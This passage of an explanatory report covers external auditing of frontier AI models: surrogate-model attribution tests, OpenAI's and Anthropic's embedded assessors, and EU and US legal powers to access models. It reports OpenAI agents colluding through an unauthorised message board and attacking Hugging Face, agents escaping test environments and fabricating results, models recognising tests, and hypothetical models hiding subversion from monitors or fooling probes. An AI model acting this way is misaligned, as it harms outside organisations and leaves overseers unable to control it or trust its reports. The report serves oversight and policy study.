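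Agreement between models was weaker on most of the other tasks, but the pattern was similar. On WinoGrande, where a model fills a blank in a sentence, median agreement was only 0.22 for log-odds and 0.15 for attributions. On BoolQ, models from the same family agreed only slightly more than models from different families. In a test that changed the system prompt instead of deleting sentences, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 still gave very similar answers, but their attributions had almost nothing in common. Even an earlier model from the same developer can therefore be a poor guide to a later one.

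A surrogate can still work well on some questions, and an auditor can partly predict which. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to predict which sentence most affected GPT-4o's answer. On the third of questions where Qwen's own answer depended most on a single sentence, it picked the right one 82 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question and 29 per cent for chance. On the remaining questions, Qwen was right 47 per cent of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help distinguish the two groups.

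The method failed on the closed models' mistakes, which an auditor would most want explained. When a closed model answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly, Qwen picked the right sentence only 40 to 49 per cent of the time, even on its best third of questions. Qwen did much better when it had made the same mistake as the closed model. It also did worse when its own answer was "false", perhaps because such an answer often depends on something the passage leaves out, which deleting sentences cannot reveal.

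These experiments used short answers from a fixed list. They don't show whether a deception feature in GLM-5 has a counterpart in Claude, or whether steering affects both models in the same way, but they do shift the burden of proof to anyone who claims that findings about one model apply to the other. Assuming that models are alike is also risky because their safety-relevant behaviour can differ widely. In tests by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, evaluation awareness ranged from 17 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro to nearly 80 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, as reported in The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

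Methods probably carry over to other models better than findings do. The bookshelf experiment gives Anthropic and its auditors a good reason to try the same vector on Claude, though it doesn't show how Claude would respond.

### What the weights leave out

The best open-weight models are also weaker than the best closed ones. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, and found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The gap depends on the task. GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. But according to Clark, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 got about as far on a long simulated attack as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

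Developers' own benchmarks can make the gap between open-weight and closed models look smaller than independent tests do. Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), shows the model beating Opus 4.5 on HLE, a set of very hard exam questions, when both could use tools. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July and found that it trailed the leading US closed models on hacking.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so in December 2026 open models probably still trail closed ones by some months. The gap is longer counting models that developers use only internally. Auditors of open models may therefore not see a danger until half a year after it first appears in a closed model.

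Auditors can also learn little from weights about how a developer made a model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, but auditors would probably need the training data to settle the question, and the weights don't include it.

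Some developers publish more than the finished weights. OLMo 3 comes with copies saved at successive stages of training, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that Bharadwaj and Kirk used them to trace when the model began to mention tests. The model rarely mentioned tests during pretraining. It did so much more often after fine-tuning on example answers, less often after training on people's preferences between answers, and more often again after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. An auditor with only the final weights could have seen that the model mentioned tests, but not which stages of training had caused it.

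A download also omits a commercial product's system prompt, filters and monitors, and the logs of what the model did for real users. If a company says its monitors catch most misuse, an auditor can't check this from the weights. An open-weight model may have no single set of monitors to check, because each company that hosts it adds its own, and people who run it at home may use none.

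## OpenAI's embedded assessors and Anthropic's agreement with METR

An auditor can check a company's monitors, training data or unreleased models only if the company grants access. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each admitted a few organisations as embedded assessors, meaning outside evaluators who work within a developer's systems under an agreement. The agreements are private, so each company decides whom to admit and keeps some control over what the assessors see and publish.

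### What tests of finished models miss

Until recently, outside evaluators often worked on a model's final checkpoint (the last copy saved during training) shortly before release, and they sometimes had very little time. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of the firm's tests, shows that Apollo had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read its written reasoning on only two of them.

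Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) sets out three limits of such tests. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. For example, the model might run unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where it uses the model. Finally, evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort the results.

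OpenAI's experience supports the first point. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when staff began using a model trained for long tasks, it failed in ways that the company's pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before letting some staff use the model again.

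A public interface would not have filled this gap. If OpenAI had offered Ember's functions for GPT-6 Astra, users could have studied how the released model responded to their own prompts, but not its earlier checkpoints, what OpenAI's agents did inside the company, or the monitors that should have caught them.

### Six days on the Hugging Face breach

Apollo's main example is a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a summary from Argentina's defence university, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Apollo argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier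 in development.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes their statement that they took no payment from the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

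The investigators could read the agents' reasoning as well as their messages. In one case, an agent worked out that another was probably uploading malicious datasets to Hugging Face and decided not to take part, which an outsider could not have learned from the damage alone.

But the scope was narrow. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Even if the three investigators worked all six days and divided the messages among them, each would have had to read nearly 3,900 a day. The investigation also concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July, largely leaving aside some earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Such an investigation can describe what the agents did and how they reasoned about it, but it is much less able to explain why training produced agents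 that behaved this way.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since also asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. By then, METR had documented 44 cases in which leading developers' agents escaped from test environments, fabricated results or went against what their users wanted.

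### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei cited the precedent of banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

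OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. OpenAI and Anthropic also made a weaker commitment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could meet that pledge with a short contract on a single topic, which would give evaluators much less than employee-like access.

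Later that month, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that assessors must give OpenAI time to fix what they find before they publish it. This is normal for security flaws, because attackers could exploit a flaw that is published before it is fixed. It makes less sense for a finding that the company's tests are weak, because publishing that immediately endangers nobody.

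### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | Question | Time and staff | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would its safeguards detect this? | Six people for four months | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, approved staff |
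| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about a training run, and how can OpenAI fix the problems? | Interpretability researchers on site | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests and monitors missed? | Two assessments, with the second (on monitors) agreed provisionally | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run |
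| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | Six weeks from early December, with staff whom OpenAI approves | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, with their raw reasoning; selected tests; past transcripts |

Goodfire's work centres on activations and features, while the other three will rely mostly on conversations with models, transcripts and company records. This fits AuditBench, in which the best auditing tools did not use the models' internals. It also suggests that experienced evaluators now value outside-the-box access at least as much as white-box access.

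Apollo's assessment is the closest of the four to an audit, because it tests stated claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion, meaning covert attempts to defeat OpenAI's controls.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If models can plan subversion without revealing it in their reasoning, a clean record of internal use may only mean that the monitors missed the subversion. All four are difficult to prove, since three are claims that something did not happen and the fourth concerns reasoning that perhaps nobody has seen yet.

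METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within one training run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI. It could therefore find an unforeseen kind of misbehaviour in that run, but it would have no direct way to find the same behaviour if it began in a smaller run that OpenAI did not offer.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one assessor's terms in unusual detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies equipment and desks. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. Transluce will publicly report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

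Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will learn nothing from this pilot about these models, which Apollo argues are a major source of risk. The board committee will receive the full, unredacted findings, so somebody outside OpenAI's management will know about any serious fault that Transluce finds. But the committee belongs to the company's own foundation and is no substitute for the public, or for rival researchers who could dispute the findings.

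### Apollo's right to describe its limits

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, even when that information is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

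In return, Apollo can tell readers about the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". Suppose an employee mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in May. Apollo checks the monitoring records, finds them inconclusive, and asks OpenAI to attest to the statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can't mention the two weeks, but it can report that OpenAI refused an attestation and that this weakens Apollo's conclusion about internal use.

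A reader of that report would know that something was missing, but not whether it was a damaging fact or a harmless trade secret. The right still gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often, because each refusal makes the published conclusion look weaker.

It is also a clear improvement on earlier terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers had to submit publications for OpenAI's written approval, and the contract's own terms counted as confidential information, so a tester could have needed OpenAI's permission even to explain why a report was incomplete.

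### Goodfire: assessor or contractor?

Within a year of closing Ember's public API, Goodfire was working on the internals of OpenAI's models. Outsiders have far more to learn from these closed models than they did from the Llama models on Ember, but only Goodfire's on-site researchers will be able to examine them.

Goodfire's main aim at OpenAI is to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work goes on.

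Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and there is good reason to agree. Goodfire is there to help a client improve its model, while Apollo has four stated claims to test. Goodfire already sells research contracts, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered compensation to all its outside assessors, so OpenAI may well be paying Goodfire too.

There is also some reason to see Goodfire as an assessor. It is a separate company with its own tools, and it could notice faults that OpenAI's researchers have overlooked or grown used to. If it finds that a training run is teaching a model to cheat, telling the people who can stop the run may prevent more harm than a public report six months later. Financial auditors also take money from the companies they audit and report problems to management.

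Financial auditors sign a public opinion on the accounts, and Goodfire has no equivalent duty. It could publish an interesting method and leave out an embarrassing result without breaking any promise it has announced. Its work is therefore better described as contract work than as an audit, though it may produce public evidence. Goodfire could bring it much closer to an audit by naming the claim it will test in advance and publishing the result either way.

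Goodfire's ties to both companies complicate the matter. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, as staff tried to understand the security breaches their AI had caused. It also says that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, backs Goodfire. Mowshowitz writes that Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could do more good as a separate company.

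A harsh finding about OpenAI could help one of Goodfire's investors, while a favorable one could please a client that has considered buying the company. Neither tie means that Goodfire will bias its results, and it reportedly turned down more than $5 billion, which is some evidence that it values its independence. But readers of its findings should know about both ties. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are at least the right tools for this problem.

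An assessor that helps repair a training run and later judges the resulting model is partly judging its own repairs, which could create a further conflict. Goodfire has also developed ways to use interpretability to shape a model during training. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's leaders acknowledge that these techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet. A model trained to satisfy a probe may learn to fool it, which would make the probe useless as evidence in an audit. Monitoring and debugging don't require this kind of training, so Goodfire can avoid the problem if OpenAI keeps that work separate from it.

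Outsiders will have trouble checking Goodfire's findings at OpenAI, whatever Goodfire's motives. The nonprofit Ai2 publishes intermediate checkpoints and training recipes for its open model, OLMo. When Goodfire studied OLMo, it could therefore change one part of the training and measure the effect against the official checkpoints, and a sceptic can repeat the whole experiment. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat a study of OpenAI's training runs, and the few people inside who can are not independent.

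### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Critics argue that the pilots fall well short of what Altman promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

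This matters because employees can tell an auditor which questions to ask. An auditor with the complete records of one training run might never learn that staff were more worried about another run. Employees are also less likely to raise such a worry if their employer will hear about the conversation first.

Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, wrote on X that the September promise was "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI had fired Korbak and two other safety researchers in October, saying they broke rules on handling sensitive information, which they dispute. Korbak knows first-hand how the company treats evaluators, but he also has a grievance against it.

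Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily and chose credible partners, but he says they do not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible, but did not mention Altman's stronger commitment.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that there is a process for assessors to get official statements about things they learn informally.

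The critics are right about the promise. Even Transluce, which agreed to take part, says its access "is not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. OpenAI's stronger defence is that the pilots are a first step. There is some evidence for this, since OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow up in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and broader access, though they have not settled the details.

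GovAI's paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published between Altman's pledge and the pilots, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate a dispute. It says assessments should cover how a company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. OpenAI's pilots cover much of the first and third areas and give Transluce a way to escalate disputes. But Apollo's pilot lasts only four months and Transluce's only six weeks, so assessing a problem that emerges the following summer would require a new agreement.

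*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which Apollo Research published before its own pilot began, argues that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about developing frontier models. None of the terms above can guarantee that influence, since OpenAI could give Apollo everything it asks for and still train the next model before the report comes out.

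### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced its own arrangement on 15 October. It gave six METR staff employee-like access to its internal tools and systems, along with company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

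Anthropic's agreement gives METR broader access than anything OpenAI has offered. METR's staff can follow a problem from one system to another at Anthropic, but at OpenAI they can investigate freely only within one training run. The agreement also improves on an exercise earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, but each developer approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

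Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. It wants evaluators to see that material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public instead. METR's first report after the announcement shows how difficult sharing that evidence can be.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

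Anthropic's redactions could serve a narrow purpose and still remove most of the evidence. That was likely in this report, because a competitor would want details of how a company speeds up its research. A report on whether Anthropic's monitors cover all its agents might lose much less. The two companies' terms therefore differ less in practice than on paper, at least on commercially sensitive topics. With either company, the evaluator can disclose that evidence is missing but can't let readers judge that evidence for themselves.

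METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. Another expert might have read the same material differently, but nobody else can see it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which makes METR's independence more important.

A month before the agreement, Gyges argued that METR isn't independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job.

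The accounting comparison is fair, but there are many accounting firms and very few people who can assess a frontier developer's research, most of whom know one another. METR has been more open about its ties and about Anthropic's redactions than it had to be. More evaluators would help, especially from outside this circle, and Anthropic is in early talks with several, including Hugging Face. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If a second team could repeat METR's analysis on the unredacted evidence, readers would not have to rely on one organisation's interpretation.

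Gyges' objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. The law entitles bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, to stay in a bank even if the bank wants them to leave. METR works at Anthropic, and all four assessors work at OpenAI, because the companies agreed to have them.

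## Access required by law and the levels researchers propose

A law can give auditors access that a company can't later withdraw. The main example for AI is the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission order a developer to give it access to a closed model. The Act gives this access to the Commission and the experts it appoints, not to outside auditors in general.

### What the Commission can demand

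The power comes from Article 92 of the Act. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model on either of two grounds:

- to check whether the developer complies with the Act, if the information it has already requested under Article 91 is insufficient
- to investigate systemic risks from one of the most advanced models

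Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm, such as cyber offence or loss of control over a model. An investigation may follow an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Before any evaluation, the AI Office must consult a board of member states' representatives, and it may talk to the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. When the office demands access, it must state the purpose, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

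Article 92 mentions only access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), go further and list the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have.

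The regulation does not name activations or steering, and it leaves "system state" undefined. But a model's activations are the most obvious part of its state while it processes text, and steering modifies them, so the Commission could very probably demand both. If a court read the phrase more narrowly, the Commission could still ask for the weights and compute the activations itself.

The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission would be justified in steering a model if it suspected the model was hiding a dangerous ability, but not to settle a dispute over copyright paperwork. The regulation doesn't clearly require a developer to build new tools. The Commission could probably ask to use a dictionary of features that Anthropic's staff already use for the model, but would probably have to train its own if none existed.

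Other rules deal with problems that auditors face under voluntary arrangements. Anthropic reserved the right to monitor the testers of its Beta Steering API, but the Commission may require a developer to switch off logs that would record the Commission's work. The Commission may also set minimum speeds, so a developer can't nominally comply by providing an interface too slow to use.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the Scientific Panel. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This rule could affect METR, Apollo Research and the other organisations that now work inside OpenAI or Anthropic by agreement. It doesn't bar them, but the people with the most relevant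 experience will also have the most ties to developers to explain. A developer may object in writing to an expert but can't veto the appointment.

Article 92 gives evaluators a much stronger claim than a voluntary agreement does to examine the right model, choose their own questions and get truthful answers. However, the experts must protect confidential information, and neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires the Commission to publish their findings. The public could therefore learn less from a compulsory evaluation of Claude than from one of METR's voluntary reports.

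The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, as saying that blocking a model evaluation "is finable on its own", even if the company has broken no other rule. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of an infringement, before opening formal proceedings.

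### What the Code of Practice asks for

The AI Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risks themselves. They can show that they comply by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety and security chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess each model, unless the model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe or they can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

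The Code comes closer than Article 92 to describing an interpretability interface. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code's examples of "adequate" access are activations, gradients, raw output scores, written reasoning and the model versions with the fewest safeguards. These are only examples, so a developer can argue that a particular test doesn't need them. The Code also treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo had only three days with a near-final GPT-6 Astra.

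The standard for appropriate access depends partly on the state of the art, so it can rise as companies' practice improves. If several developers give evaluators employee-like access, the AI Office will find it easier to argue that others should too. It already seems interested. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, the AI Office invites experts to a January workshop on embedded evaluations. The questions include what evaluators should see, how long a company may delay publication, and whether reports should state how redactions affect their conclusions. But companies may hesitate to offer generous access if regulators could later expect it as standard.

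### The first months of enforcement

According to The Next Web, the Commission spent months seeking access to Anthropic's closed Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026. The Commission could not compel access at the time, but after August it could have set a deadline.

So far the AI Office has mostly used its new powers to ask for information. It sent the first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety obligations.

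OpenAI and Anthropic then came under closer scrutiny because their agents had broken out of test environments that summer and hacked outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The inclusion of external evaluation suggests that regulators want to know who has examined a model as well as what the company thinks of it.

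*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open in December 2026 or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. The Commission had apparently not yet used its power to demand access to a model in either case, and nobody knows how a developer would respond to an order to hand over activations.

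### The research exemption

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover these incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, also leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

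People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg, however, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act gives this view some support. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. Including development would mean little if everything before release were exempt.

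Under the Act, the exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. This is a weaker argument for the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and these agents were supposed to stay inside it. The Commission's case looks stronger for a model the company later released than for one it never intended to sell.

The outcome matters to auditors because some of the worst risks may come from models that companies use only internally. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could demand the activations of a released model but not those of a more capable model the company keeps for its own research. A developer could then avoid compulsory evaluation of its most dangerous model by not releasing it.

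### A precedent for outside researchers

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives outside researchers their own route to companies' data. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, a researcher who wants a platform's non-public data goes through these steps:

1. The researcher applies to a national regulator with a project on systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure.
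2. The regulator checks the application and, if it approves, orders the platform to provide the data.
3. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to meet the request.
4. The researcher publishes the results free of charge.

This would suit auditors of AI models in ways that Article 92 does not, because the researcher chooses the question and publication is a condition of access. The platform must also offer an alternative when it refuses a request, which could be useful for model internals. For example, a developer that wouldn't release raw activations might offer to run the researcher's probe on its own servers.

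The scheme has been slow to start. The Digital Services Act took full effect in February 2024, but researchers couldn't apply for non-public data until the detailed rules came into force on 29 October 2025. They already had a right to publicly accessible data, such as public posts, but platforms resisted that too. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made researchers go through burdensome procedures, and that December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. A legal right to data doesn't guarantee prompt access, although the fine shows that the Commission will enforce it.

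A version of this law for AI would also need to cover experiments. Researchers can answer many questions about a social network from saved posts, but an auditor who wants to know what causes a model's behaviour has to run the model, change something and run it again. The law would have to require the developer to keep the same version of the model available throughout the study.

### American law and proposals

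California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model, notify the state of serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but they don't have to hire an independent auditor or give anyone access to a model's internals. An earlier draft required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

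SB 53 can still help auditors, because a published framework contains claims they could check and a whistleblower can tell them where to look. But auditors need the company's permission to check those claims.

A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go further. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025, and it would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The department could ask for code, training data and model weights, and a company that deployed a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Like Article 92, the bill would give access to the government, not to independent auditors. A milder proposal, the VET AI Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines for outside assessments. These might make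 audits easier to compare, but companies could still refuse to be audited.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a middle course in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His outline for legislation includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. Requiring inside evaluators would answer the objection that METR works at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic wants it there. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. That is a reasonable worry about any law that a regulated company helps write, and it would be most serious if companies could choose their own evaluators or if the rules applied to small competitors that can't afford them.

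### Three levels of access

None of these laws specifies exactly what an auditor should receive for a particular kind of risk. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the one before. Its researchers think these levels correspond to the different standards of appropriate access in the EU's Code.

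| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Queries, training checkpoints, versions without safety training, written reasoning, filters that the auditor can turn off | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards, basic statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "state of the art" | Fine-tuning on the auditor's data, control over how the model picks tokens, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Settings of the deployed product, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
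| AL3, "more innovative" | Full activations, gradients and output scores, fine-tuning towards the auditor's own objective, full access to the filters | Detailed breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

AL1 might be enough for a minor update, while AL3 might suit a model whose abilities have increased so much that its release depends on the audit. The researchers consider AL2 clearly feasible for the companies already.

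A feature interface like Ember doesn't fit any of the levels. The paper classes some access to activations as grey-box, which would suggest AL2, but its list for AL2 omits them. Steering resembles AL3's ability to view and change a model's internal states, but AL3 also includes gradients, which Ember didn't offer. Because the levels are cumulative, a company that hosted a feature interface for a closed model would still not reach AL1 if auditors couldn't test earlier checkpoints or versions without safety training.

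This result makes sense because AL1 already covers several things that features can't replace. But none of the three lists includes control over the prompt's format, which the most successful tools in AuditBench needed.

The levels also need regular updating, as the paper acknowledges. In January 2026, its researchers knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model. By November, Goodfire had an agreement to study the internals of OpenAI's models on site. If such agreements become common, some of what the paper calls innovative could soon be the state of the art.

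### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for how much confidence an audit of a whole company can justify, and access is only one part of that scale.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Rough cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box tests of several versions, output scores, some documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that are hard to bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
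| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

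Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain, but a $1 million audit costs far less than the €600 million fine in the earlier example, so price alone is a poor reason for a leading developer to refuse one.

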